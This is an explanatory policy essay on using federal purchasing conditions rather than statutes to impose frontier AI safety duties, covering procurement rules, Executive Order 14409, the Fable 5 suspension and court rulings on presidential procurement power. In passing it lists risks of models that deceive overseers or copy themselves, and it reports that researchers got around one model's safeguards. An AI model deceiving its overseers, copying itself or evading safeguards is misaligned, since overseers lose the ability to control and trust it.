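# Purchasing Conditions and Direct Regulation as Routes to Frontier AI Safety

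## What are purchasing conditions, and how do they differ from direct regulation?

A purchasing condition is a duty that a company must accept to win a government contract, keep it or collect payment under it. Direct regulation is a duty that a statute, or an agency rule made under one, places on every company within its scope, whether or not the company sells to the government. The United States government can use either approach with the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because it makes law for them and is also one of their customers. It can require all of them by law to take safety precautions, or it can decline to buy from any that do not.

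Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Many publish a safety framework, a document describing which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, also tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, which by May 2026 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. In early December 2026 no federal statute on frontier AI was in force, though members of Congress had proposed several.

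### How an agency buys an AI system

Federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US federal contracts. For AI, they also follow *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a memorandum from Russell Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Vought told agencies to start by convening a team from several specialisms, listing the likely risks, and judging whether the system will probably serve "high-impact" uses, such as decisions that affect a person's rights, safety or access to public services. The memorandum does not cover the intelligence agencies or AI inside national security systems, so some of the most sensitive buyers work under other rules.

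The agency then issues a solicitation, a document that invites offers and sets out what the agency wants, the contract terms and the factors it will use to judge offers. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)'s *Subpart 15.3* (2026), officials may score offers only on those factors. The restriction comes from statute, so rewriting the FAR would not remove it. Agencies have broad discretion in choosing the factors. They must nearly always consider price, and they must consider quality in some form, but they may also add a safety factor. They must add it before offers arrive, so an agency that discovers a safety concern during scoring cannot simply mark a bidder down for it.

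Vought also told agencies to test the systems on offer as far as practicable before choosing one. The contracting officer, who has authority to sign for the government, makes the award. While the contract runs, it must let the agency check the system regularly, for instance every quarter. The vendor must give the agency enough access and time for an independent evaluation, which should use test data the vendor cannot see. Agencies may also require a vendor to go back to an older version of a model if a new one falls short.

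An agency can terminate a contract early for default, if the contractor breaks the terms, or "for convenience", which requires no fault, only a judgement that ending the contract serves the government's interest. The Congressional Research Service's *The Government's Broad Power to Terminate Procurement Contracts* (2025) describes how much discretion courts have allowed agencies in terminating for convenience. A contractor who alleges bad faith needs something close to clear and convincing evidence, and few have met that standard. After a termination for convenience, the government usually pays for the work done, a reasonable profit on that work, and certain other costs, but not the profit the contractor expected from the rest of the contract.

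Many purchases skip most of this sequence. An agency can place an order under a standing contract that someone else, often the General Services Administration (GSA), has already negotiated. Civilian agencies buy much of their commercial technology through GSA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts*, a March 2025 executive order directed agencies to use GSA's governmentwide contracts more. One term in such a contract can therefore cover purchases by many agencies.

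### Where a safety duty can enter

Suppose an agency wants a general-purpose model for its staff, and wants to know that the developer has tested whether the model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The agency could add this testing requirement at any of four points in the buying process.

The agency can make the test a pass/fail requirement, which disqualifies any bidder that submits no results, however good or cheap its model. Or it can give a higher technical rating to bidders with thorough results, while bidders without them can still win. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls the first a "floor" and the second a "discriminator" in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026). Tillipman thinks the discriminator is often stronger at first, because companies change their behaviour to gain the advantage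 before anyone has announced a mandate. This seems right where several sellers are closely matched, but where one model is far ahead on the agency's main task, a few points for testing will not change who wins.

A third route is the finding of responsibility. Before making an award, a contracting officer must find that the bidder is "responsible". Manuel (2014), in *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation*, explains that responsibility concerns the contractor, whereas price and qualifications concern the offer. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.104-1 General standards* (2026) include adequate finances, a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics, and the necessary operational controls, among them "safety programs". The full wording ties those programs to the materials or services that the contractor will supply. An officer could therefore reasonably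 ask whether a developer has a working procedure for testing the model on offer. It would be much harder to justify failing the developer over a research model that it has no plan to sell.

In *Retooling the Acquisition Gateway for Responsible AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), law professor David Rubenstein proposed using purchasing conditions for AI. Under his proposal, bidders might have to allow independent audits of their systems to qualify for a particular contract or class of purchases.

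Finally, the agency can write the duty into the contract as a clause requiring the developer to test each new version before supplying it and report the findings. Under the other three routes, the agency examines a bidder only once, before award. A clause still applies after award, which matters because the developer may replace the product several times during the contract. A prime contractor that has accepted the clause can also impose it on its own suppliers, a practice known as flow-down. As Tillipman points out, a model developer that never signs a government contract may still face the government's terms through a customer that has signed one.

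All four depend on somebody being able to check the answer. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024) drew on interviews with officials and outside experts and found that agencies had limited capacity to evaluate AI vendors and monitored contracts too little after signing them. Tillipman doubts that ordinary buying teams can assess a frontier model's cyber capabilities from scratch, and expects them to rely on a central tester. This has begun to happen, with CAISI agreeing in March 2026 to support evaluations for USAi, the GSA platform on which agencies try out and adopt AI.

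### Product-level and company-level conditions

The biological weapons clause can take two forms. A product-level condition would require the developer to test any model it delivers under the contract. A company-level condition would require the developer to test every model it trains above some level of capability, including models the government never buys.

Under a product-level condition, a developer could deliver a tested model while running a stronger, untested one internally. A company-level condition covers both models, and for any firm that signs, it has much the same effect as a law. But it is harder to enforce, because an agency can examine the model it receives but must rely on the developer's word about the rest, unless the contract gives it a right to inspect. It raises a legal question, too, about how far a buyer's legitimate interest extends beyond the product it is buying.

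Current purchasing conditions apply mostly at the product level. The contract terms that Vought requires on testing, monitoring, privacy and data rights all concern the system or service the agency acquires. The gap between the two forms narrows when a developer sells the same underlying model to everybody, because testing the government's copy also tests the public's, but it stays wide for models that a developer keeps to itself.

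### Who writes the terms

Congress can set purchasing conditions by statute. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, for example, requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Such a law is still not direct regulation in the sense used here, because it binds the agencies and affects companies only if they want to sell to the government.

The President can issue an executive order without Congress, and OMB can turn it into instructions for agencies. The FAR Council writes the FAR. Its members are the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy (an OMB official), the Secretary of Defense, and the heads of GSA and NASA. Agencies add their own supplements to the FAR, and GSA sets the terms of the standing contracts it runs for other agencies.

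Individual contracting officers, at the lowest level, have more freedom than a newcomer might expect. The FAR Council's new text for the opening part of the FAR, reproduced in the Department of Energy's *Part 1* (2025), says that buying officials may assume they can use any practice that is in the government's best interest, unless the FAR addresses it or a law, executive order or other regulation forbids it. An officer would therefore not need to wait for a government-wide policy to request, in one solicitation, evidence that a model had been tested for biological weapons risks.

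Changing the FAR normally takes formal rulemaking, in which the FAR Council publishes a draft, collects comments and issues a final rule. A class deviation, which allows a whole class of contracts to depart from acquisition rules, is faster because it can take effect before formal rulemaking. Under the overhauled text, an agency head who wants one generally needs the Council's approval. If the Council doesn't answer within five business days, or 24 hours for an urgent request, the agency may go ahead.

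The government recently used this shortcut on the entire FAR. In 2025 the Council posted model deviations on a website, and agencies had 30 days to adopt them, according to the National Law Review. The Department of Homeland Security told its contracting officers to follow the new text of Part 1 instead of the codified version. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, reports that virtually every other agency adopted the models too. The first formal proposals appeared only in June 2026. By late September, the Council had started eight of twelve rulemakings and had given no date for final rules, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). By then, agencies had been buying under the new text for about a year.

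Even a quick rule change can take time to reach contracts. FAR changes ordinarily apply to new solicitations, and a contracting officer who wants to add one to an existing contract has to offer the contractor something of value in return. New competitions also take time. The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* cites audit figures showing that the Defense Department averaged 31 days from solicitation to award for all competitive contracts, and 322 days for high-value ones, in fiscal years 2019 to 2022.

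### The two routes compared

Direct regulation begins with Congress. A statute can state the duty itself, or it can authorize an agency to write rules. The agency usually has to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before the rule becomes binding.

| | Purchasing condition | Direct regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Companies that sell to the government, and suppliers who accept the term through flow-down | Every company within the statute's scope |
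| Who can impose it | Congress, the President, OMB, the FAR Council, an agency, or one contracting officer for one contract | Congress, or an agency acting under a statute |
| How fast | Days or weeks for a class deviation or a new solicitation; longer to reach existing contracts | Often years, counting both the statute and any rulemaking |
| Penalty | Loss of the award, the payment or the contract; damages for false statements | Whatever the statute provides, commonly fines and court orders |
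| Who can challenge it | Mainly bidders and contractors | Regulated companies, and others who can show that the rule harms them |
| How it ends | A new order, memorandum, deviation or contract change | Repeal, a new rulemaking or a court ruling |

The penalties differ in kind as well as in size. An agency that catches a developer skipping its tests can stop paying and end the contract, but the contract gives it no power to stop the developer from selling the same model to others. A statute can give it that power. The most serious financial risk under purchasing conditions comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment. A developer that falsely certified its biological weapons testing could face such a suit.

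Few parties can challenge purchasing conditions. A bidder can protest the terms of a solicitation, and a contractor can take a dispute to the Court of Federal Claims or a board of contract appeals, but a member of the public who thinks the safety terms are too weak has no comparable route. Even a bidder's options may be limited if the standard is secret. Under Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, officials use a classified benchmark to categorize some frontier models. Tillipman argues that a bidder may be able to protest the visible terms of a solicitation but not the benchmark behind them.

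Purchasing conditions are also easy to withdraw. Vought's memorandum rescinded and replaced OMB's 2024 memorandum on the same subject without a vote in Congress. Conditions in the FAR are somewhat harder to withdraw, though OMB (2026) has announced a review of the rules at least every four years. Some conditions do last, such as FedRAMP, the scheme by which the government approves the security of cloud services. It started as OMB guidance and became in practice a requirement for selling those services to agencies. Congress later wrote it into statute, so a new OMB director can no longer abolish it by memorandum.

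## Why do some hold that contract conditions can work before Congress acts?

The President can change federal purchasing terms without Congress, and supporters of the purchasing route want the government to use that power now. Frontier developers want federal contracts, so the government could require their models to pass a safety review before it buys from them. The group behind one of the most detailed versions of this proposal also wants legislation, and sees contracts as a way to start enforcing safety duties in the meantime.

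### The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House began to consider screening frontier models before release. On May 11, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a Washington policy group, sent President Trump a letter that supported screening and suggested how to enforce it.

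Brad Carson, the group's president, wanted the review to apply to developers rather than particular models. It would cover a frontier developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI products and services. Affiliated companies would count as one, so a developer could not avoid review by splitting up. Carson argued that a threshold based on a model's technical features would soon go out of date, because a system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and the computing power behind it. Dollar thresholds would also spare small firms.

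The White House's reported plan dealt with cyber capabilities. Carson asked the White House to add chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons at a minimum, and to consider other risks, such as models that deceive their overseers, copy themselves or automate AI research.

Carson wanted CAISI and its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to write the testing methods. The government would make its contracts conditional on the developer completing the evaluation and receiving "a greenlight for release". Developers would also have to report on cyber and weapons risks under Title VII of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. That reporting duty would be direct regulation, so even this proposal does not rely on contracts alone.

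Godoy's Reuters report, *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, presented the contract condition as a review that companies must pass to be eligible. On that reading, the condition applies to the whole company, so a developer that released an unapproved model to the public could lose federal business even if the agency wanted a different model that had passed. Carson did not say what should happen to a developer with one approved model and one rejected model.

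The letter also proposed safeguards against abuse. Reviewers would step aside while their agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer under review. This mattered at the time because the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic. The government would keep a public catalogue of its testing methods and findings, leaving out trade secrets and dangerous details. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, could inspect the process.

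Carson did not expect an executive order to be enough, because the next administration could easily reverse it. The letter urged Trump to work with Congress to write the whole regime into law, and to create an enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could impose civil penalties.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, three weeks after the letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for review before release but attaches no contract condition to that review. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up ways to measure models and for developers to submit them.

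A classified benchmarking process measures models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, consults other officials and decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model with modest hacking skills would not be covered even if it gave real help to someone making a biological weapon.

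Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer can help choose. These partners receive the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. The 30-day period therefore ends with this early release, which may come well before the public one.

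Industry had already won a concession. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), an earlier draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days. The final order also states that Section 3 does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models.

That disclaimer limits only the powers that Section 3 creates. Another clause preserves the authority that agencies already have by law, including their authority over purchasing. An agency that made the evaluation a term of sale could therefore argue that it was acting as a customer rather than requiring a license.

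### How the administration has carried out the order

The government's first major intervention after the order took place outside the voluntary framework, which did not yet exist. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, this followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals and reportedly gave it as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

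Fable 5 returned on July 1, after the government had blocked it for 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Supporters of the purchasing route would write similar duties into contracts, but the government obtained these in private, by blocking the product.

On June 26, OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reported that each customer's access would need approval. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Adam Conner argued that the programme was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what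 happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also describes the result as a preapproval regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents. On August 4 the White House briefed leading AI companies, which agreed to the arrangement. Outsiders know its terms only from leaks. According to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but one person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either criterion. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.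 During the review, the developer must reportedly hold the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. The limit on employees' access would be unusual because it would affect how a company uses an unreleased model internally.

In August, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation by Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". "Regularly" seems strong, since the only public cases at that point were the removal of Anthropic's models and a delay of less than two weeks for GPT-5.6, though there may have been others. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. It reported that the NSA had privately rejected or pulled back some frontier models,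 and that the administration had asked developers to pause mathematical work that might help to break encryption. The NSA denied that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

These cases are good evidence that the executive branch can delay a frontier model without a new law. They are weaker evidence that contract conditions can do so, because export controls stopped Fable 5 and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in response to a request. At most, the prospect of federal business may have made OpenAI more willing to agree to that request.

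### From a scoring advantage to a requirement

Tillipman expects contracts to make the evaluation compulsory, although the order itself disclaims compulsion, and describes three ways this could happen. One is for Congress to direct agencies to buy only evaluated models, much as it did for accessible technology. This would be the firmest basis, but it requires a vote in Congress, which the purchasing route is meant to avoid.

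The President could also order such conditions, and OMB and the agencies would then turn the order into contract terms. The administration has already done this with its policy against "woke AI". The Department of Energy now treats compliance with that policy as "material" to contract award and payment, so a false statement about compliance can lead to a fraud suit.

The least visible pathway does not rely on a government-wide rule. An individual agency gives credit for participation when it scores offers, or a contracting officer considers participation when judging whether a bidder is responsible. A large contractor may also require participation from the developer whose model it builds into its product.

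An agency buying a cyber defence tool could give a higher technical rating to bidders whose models have gone through the government's evaluation. Taking part would be voluntary, but the first bidder to do so would gain an advantage, which would give rivals a reason to follow. Once every serious bidder had taken part, the agency could make participation a pass/fail requirement without losing any offer it would have wanted. Officials also have a motive to make this change, since none wants to have chosen a model that later causes a major cyber incident.

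Tillipman adds that participation could influence purchasing decisions even where no solicitation mentions it, because buying teams could rely on a developer's statement that the government has examined its model.

However, this credential does not show that a model is safe. A covered designation means only that the model is capable enough to need special handling. An agency that rewards participation alone rewards a developer for submitting to the tests, whatever the results. The "greenlight" in Carson's letter would fix this by requiring the developer to pass, but it would also make the condition much more like a licence.

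Developers have reasons to cooperate with a voluntary scheme, because they can help write its terms and cite it to argue against a mandatory one. Tillipman believes that contractors in general lobby and sue over terms but rarely give up the government as a customer.

### Turning the White House accord into contract terms

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

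The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
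- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The signatories accepted that writing these measures into law might eventually make sense, but the accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Brandon Daniels, a technology executive who attended, said participants planned to write the principles into their own organisations' rules (Edwards, 2026, *Exiger’s Brandon Daniels*).

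A contract could give such promises legal force. An agency might require a developer to maintain the four layers, deliver the external auditor's report every year and disclose any serious unfixed problem. A developer that skipped the audit or falsely certified it would risk the usual contract penalties. Companies that have publicly promised these measures would also find it awkward to reject them as unreasonable when a buyer asked for them.

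But the agency would have to do more than copy the text. The companies agreed to work out standards and best practices at later meetings, so somebody still has to decide what the auditor examines and how quickly a developer must fix a fault. If the agency adopts whatever the companies settle on, its suppliers will have written its safety terms. The accord also covers training, which takes place before there is a product to deliver, so a clause reproducing the whole accord would be a company-level condition.

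### What each claim would have to show

Supporters of the purchasing route make several claims, which can be accepted or rejected separately. The most common is that contracts are faster than laws. An agency can issue a new term quickly, but a more useful measure of speed is how long it takes for a developer to run a test or fix a fault that it otherwise wouldn't have. Officials produced the framework in 60 days, which is encouraging evidence of how fast the executive branch can design a review that companies will accept, but not yet of how fast a contract can enforce one. Covering Carson's wider list of risks would probably take longer, because CAISI would need testing methods for weapons and loss of control before a clause could refer to them.

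Supporters also hold that the government needs no new statute. According to an article in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licensing scheme without a statute, and courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. Purchasing looks like a way around this, since agencies already have legal authority to choose suppliers and set terms. A safety condition that survived a bidder's legal challenge would settle the matter. A requirement to test the model on offer should be fairly easy to defend, but it would be harder to defend a requirement to obtain approval before releasing any model to the public, which a judge might well see as the licensing regime that the order disclaims.

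Supporters also argue that contract conditions can build on the government's existing testing relationships with developers. CAISI and its predecessor have worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and CAISI reports more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that allow tests before and after release. But developers gave CAISI access to their models when a poor result put no contract at risk. According to the Atlantic Council's analysis, companies may stop sharing information if their disclosures can trigger enforcement. To answer this concern, supporters would need to check whether developers share less, or share it later, once test results begin to affect sales.

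Much of the appeal of contract conditions depends on their spreading beyond federal customers. A bank or a hospital might start asking for the same evaluation, or a developer might find it cheaper to test everything than to keep a separate government product. A developer applying the federal tests to models it never offers to an agency would be good evidence of such a spread. Tillipman has described how terms could pass down a supply chain, but also observes that the administration increasingly governs public-sector and commercial AI in opposite directions, which could encourage developers to keep the two separate. Nolan found smaller labs worried that customers would move to closed models simply because they looked "government-approved". If that happened, the label would spread without any improvement in safety.

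Finally, contracts could be a trial run for legislation. Agencies would learn which tests catch real problems, what they cost and how often they delay a harmless model, and Congress could use that experience to write a law. The idea is sensible and fits Carson's plea for a statute, but Congress has to be able to see the results. Tillipman cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. A working informal scheme could also make legislation seem less urgent, which would suit companies that prefer to remain outside a binding law.

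### The secrecy of the benchmark

Tillipman objects that, because the benchmark is classified, purchasing conditions are less open than they can appear when compared with private deals between officials and companies. Anyone might read a solicitation that asks for participation in the government's frontier-model evaluation and still be unable to learn what level of capability makes a model "covered" or why one model was covered and another was not.

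The developer may not be able to find out either. The order does not prevent the NSA director from designating a model its developer never submitted. Officials share their assessments "as appropriate", so a developer cannot insist on seeing one, and the order creates no right a court could enforce. Even where nothing is classified, safety terms scattered across thousands of solicitations are much harder for the public to follow than a single bill.

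There is a good argument for keeping the government's test questions and scoring rules secret, because developers could train models to pass published tests and attackers could learn from the methods. Tillipman accepts this but objects to keeping everything else secret, particularly the standard itself. Tillipman proposes instead that CAISI publish a common method, accredited outside assessors run many of the tests, and the NSA supply its knowledge of threats in a confidential annex.

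Others have proposed similar changes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider is left to catch mistakes. Liu would give the assessment to federally funded research centres that take no money from developers and have NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Atlantic Council's analysis recommends public criteria on what triggers a restriction, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal.

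The White House had not publicly adopted any of this by mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished. The delay matters more if Tillipman is right about how voluntary schemes become requirements. When that happened with FedRAMP, cloud companies could read the baseline they had to meet. If agencies start to reward participation in the present evaluation, they will be building a requirement around a threshold that bidders cannot see, and each contract that relies on it will make the secrecy harder to undo.

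## How far may the government reach into a company's conduct through a contract?

A developer that objects to a safety condition can ask a court whether the government had the power to impose it. An agency relies on its ordinary purchasing authority when it describes the product it needs, but a President who wants the same term in contracts across the government usually relies on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, often called the Procurement Act. Most of the litigation concerns how much power that Act gives the President.

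### Economy and efficiency

The Procurement Act lets the President set any policies the President considers necessary to carry it out. Congress's declared aim was an "economical and efficient system" for procurement and supply. An order on bulk discounts clearly serves that aim. Orders on inflation, strikes or vaccination serve it indirectly, if at all, and courts disagree about how close the connection must be. According to The Government Contractor's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (2022), presidents cite this Act even for orders that also cover military contracts, because the statute behind much defence purchasing lacks similar wording.

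The leading case is *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). In November 1978 President Carter ordered voluntary limits on wage and price increases across the economy to curb inflation. Officials then required companies with federal contracts above $5 million to certify that they were complying. A company that broke the limits could lose its contract and its eligibility for others. Labor unions sued, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the programme by six votes to three.

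The majority asked whether the condition had a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency. It found that it did, because the government negotiated most of its large purchases, so a contractor that held down its prices would charge the government less. If the programme also slowed inflation, the government would save again later. The judges stressed this link to savings and denied that they were giving the President a "blank check".

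Kahn is the best precedent for company-level conditions, because Carter's limits covered the prices a firm charged all its customers. But the majority also gave weight to the fact that Presidents had for years issued orders under the Act to stop contractors from discriminating, and Congress had let them. Another appeals court had accepted the economic reasoning behind those orders, that suppliers who shut out minority workers would raise the government's costs over time. A President who imposed AI safety conditions would have no such history to cite.

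The D.C. Circuit set a limit in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Reich* (1996). President Clinton had issued an order barring agencies from contracting with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers. Federal labor law allows employers to do that, so the court struck the order down. In a 2003 case, the court explained that, at least in labor law, a clause that "seeks to set a broad policy" across all procurement counts as regulation, even though contractors accept it voluntarily. A term that an agency tailors to one purchase is more likely to count as an ordinary purchasing decision.

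This limit applies only where a condition conflicts with another statute. There is no federal frontier AI statute, so a safety condition currently has little to conflict with. That would change if Congress passed a law that set a lighter duty or deliberately left developers free to release models without approval.

### The vaccine and minimum wage rulings

In September 2021 President Biden issued an order under which contractors' employees had to be vaccinated against Covid-19. The government reasoned, much as it had in Kahn, that fewer workers would fall ill, so contractors would finish their work sooner and at lower cost. A series of federal rulings in 2022 blocked the requirement, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024).

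Some judges rejected the nexus test itself. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, reports that the federal appeals courts for the Sixth and Eleventh Circuits held that the Act's statement of purpose does not by itself give the President any power. On this view, a President must point to another provision of the Act that authorizes the condition, and savings alone are not enough. Opponents also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance.

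Biden's order setting a $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers divided the courts again. The Tenth Circuit thought the wage was sufficiently connected to efficient contracting, according to Jackson Lewis' *Tenth Circuit Upholds Court’s Refusal to Enjoin Federal Contractor Minimum Wage Hike*. In the Ninth Circuit's *State of Nebraska v. Su* (2024), two of three judges held that the wage exceeded the President's authority. The Fifth Circuit sided with the President in February 2025. Its judges declined to extend the major questions doctrine to "proprietary" authority, meaning the government's power as a buyer, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Fifth Circuit Adds New Wrinkle to Ongoing Fight Over Federal Contract Worker* (2025).

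The Supreme Court has not resolved the split. It declined to hear the Tenth Circuit case in January 2025, as Atkinson (2025) reported in *Justices Cement Biden’s $15 Federal Contractor Wage Rule for Now*. Two months later President Trump revoked the wage order, and the Fifth Circuit withdrew its decision in *Texas v. Trump* (2025) because there was nothing left to decide. The government asked the Ninth Circuit to withdraw its decision too, according to Law360's *State of Nebraska, et al v. Lori Chavez-DeRemer, et al*, so anyone relying on that decision would need to check whether the court agreed.

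| Condition | What the appeals courts decided | Present status |
|---|---|---|
| Wage and price limits (1978) | D.C. Circuit upheld them | The nexus test remains the law in the D.C. Circuit |
| Ban on employers who permanently replace strikers (1995) | D.C. Circuit struck it down | The ruling remains a precedent on conflicts with other statutes |
| Vaccination (2021) | Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against it; Ninth upheld it | Biden ended the requirement in 2023; the Ninth Circuit vacated its ruling as moot |
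| $15 minimum wage (2021) | Tenth and Fifth Circuits sided with the President; Ninth did not | Trump revoked the order in 2025; the Tenth Circuit's ruling stands; the Fifth Circuit vacated its own |

This split matters for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. A developer that objects to a government-wide order would have good reason to sue there rather than in Washington, D.C., where the same order might well survive.

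### Conditions that affect speech

A condition that Congress has authorized may still violate the Constitution. The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions bars the government from using a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right, even if it could have withheld the benefit altogether.

The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013). Congress had funded private groups to fight HIV and AIDS abroad, on condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups objected that such a statement could alienate some host governments and make it harder to work with prostitutes. The Court ruled for them, six to two. The government could refuse to fund the promotion of prostitution, because it may decide which activities its money pays for, but it could not use the money to control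 what recipients said outside the funded programme.

That case concerned grants, but contractors have free speech rights too. In 1996 the Supreme Court heard the case of a Kansas trash hauler who had criticised county officials. It held that a government can't end a contract in retaliation for protected speech unless its interests as a buyer outweigh the contractor's.

Most AI safety conditions regulate conduct, such as running a test or restricting access to a server. The doctrine would be a much greater obstacle to a clause that required a developer to endorse the government's view of AI risk or barred its staff from publishing research. A duty to report test results to the buyer falls between the two but is closer to regulating conduct, since buyers routinely ask for facts about a product.

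### The anti-DEI certifications

Trump's campaign against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes has produced the newest rulings on what a contractor must promise. Executive Order 14173, issued in January 2025, required contractors and grant recipients to certify that they ran no DEI programmes that violated federal anti-discrimination law. A false certification could lead to a suit under the False Claims Act.

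The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found in its *Order on Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that Chicago Women in Trades, a nonprofit that helps women enter skilled trades, would probably succeed on free speech grounds. The judge barred the Labor Department from enforcing the certification against any of its contractors or grantees, and in October 2025 refused to narrow that ban. When the Seventh Circuit heard the government's appeal in January 2026, the judges most sharply criticized the government's failure to say what separates lawful from unlawful DEI, according to the National Law Review.

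Other courts sided with the government. In *National Urban League v. Trump* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to block the orders. In February 2026 the Fourth Circuit vacated a separate nationwide injunction, according to Law and the Workplace's *Fourth Circuit Allows DEI-Related Executive Orders to Proceed* (2026). The plaintiffs had challenged the orders as a whole, which requires meeting a demanding standard. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the court read the certification as covering only programmes that break existing law. The court left employers free to challenge particular acts of enforcement.

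Trump then issued a more specific order in March 2026. Its clause covers "racially discriminatory DEI activities" and applies "in connection with the performance of work under this contract" (White House, *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors*, 2026). The order's stated reasons also fit the Procurement Act. Bradley's *The Dismantling of DEI Continues* (2026) quotes its claim that such activities create "artificial costs in hiring, promotion, and operations", which the government ultimately bears.

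On October 14, 2026, Adam Abelson, a federal judge in Maryland, declined to block this order while a lawsuit against it continues. He reasoned that the order prohibits only intentional discrimination, which federal law already forbids (Wiessner, 2026, *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*). The plaintiffs' lawyers said he also confirmed that the clause covers only work on the specific contract. The government is seeking to dismiss a parallel suit that nineteen states and Washington, DC, brought in the same court (Law360, *Feds Seek To Throw Out States' Challenge To DEI Contract EO*).

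Someone drafting an AI safety order could copy much of this. The order could explain how unsafe models raise the government's costs, define the duty precisely and tie it to work under the contract. But it could not copy the feature Abelson relied on, because no federal law requires a frontier developer to test for biological weapons risks. A clause requiring such tests would create a new duty instead of restating an existing one. A vague promise to develop AI "safely" would also invite the criticism that the Seventh Circuit judges made of the DEI certification, and a developer could face a fraud suit over an undefined standard.

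### The preference for ordinary commercial terms

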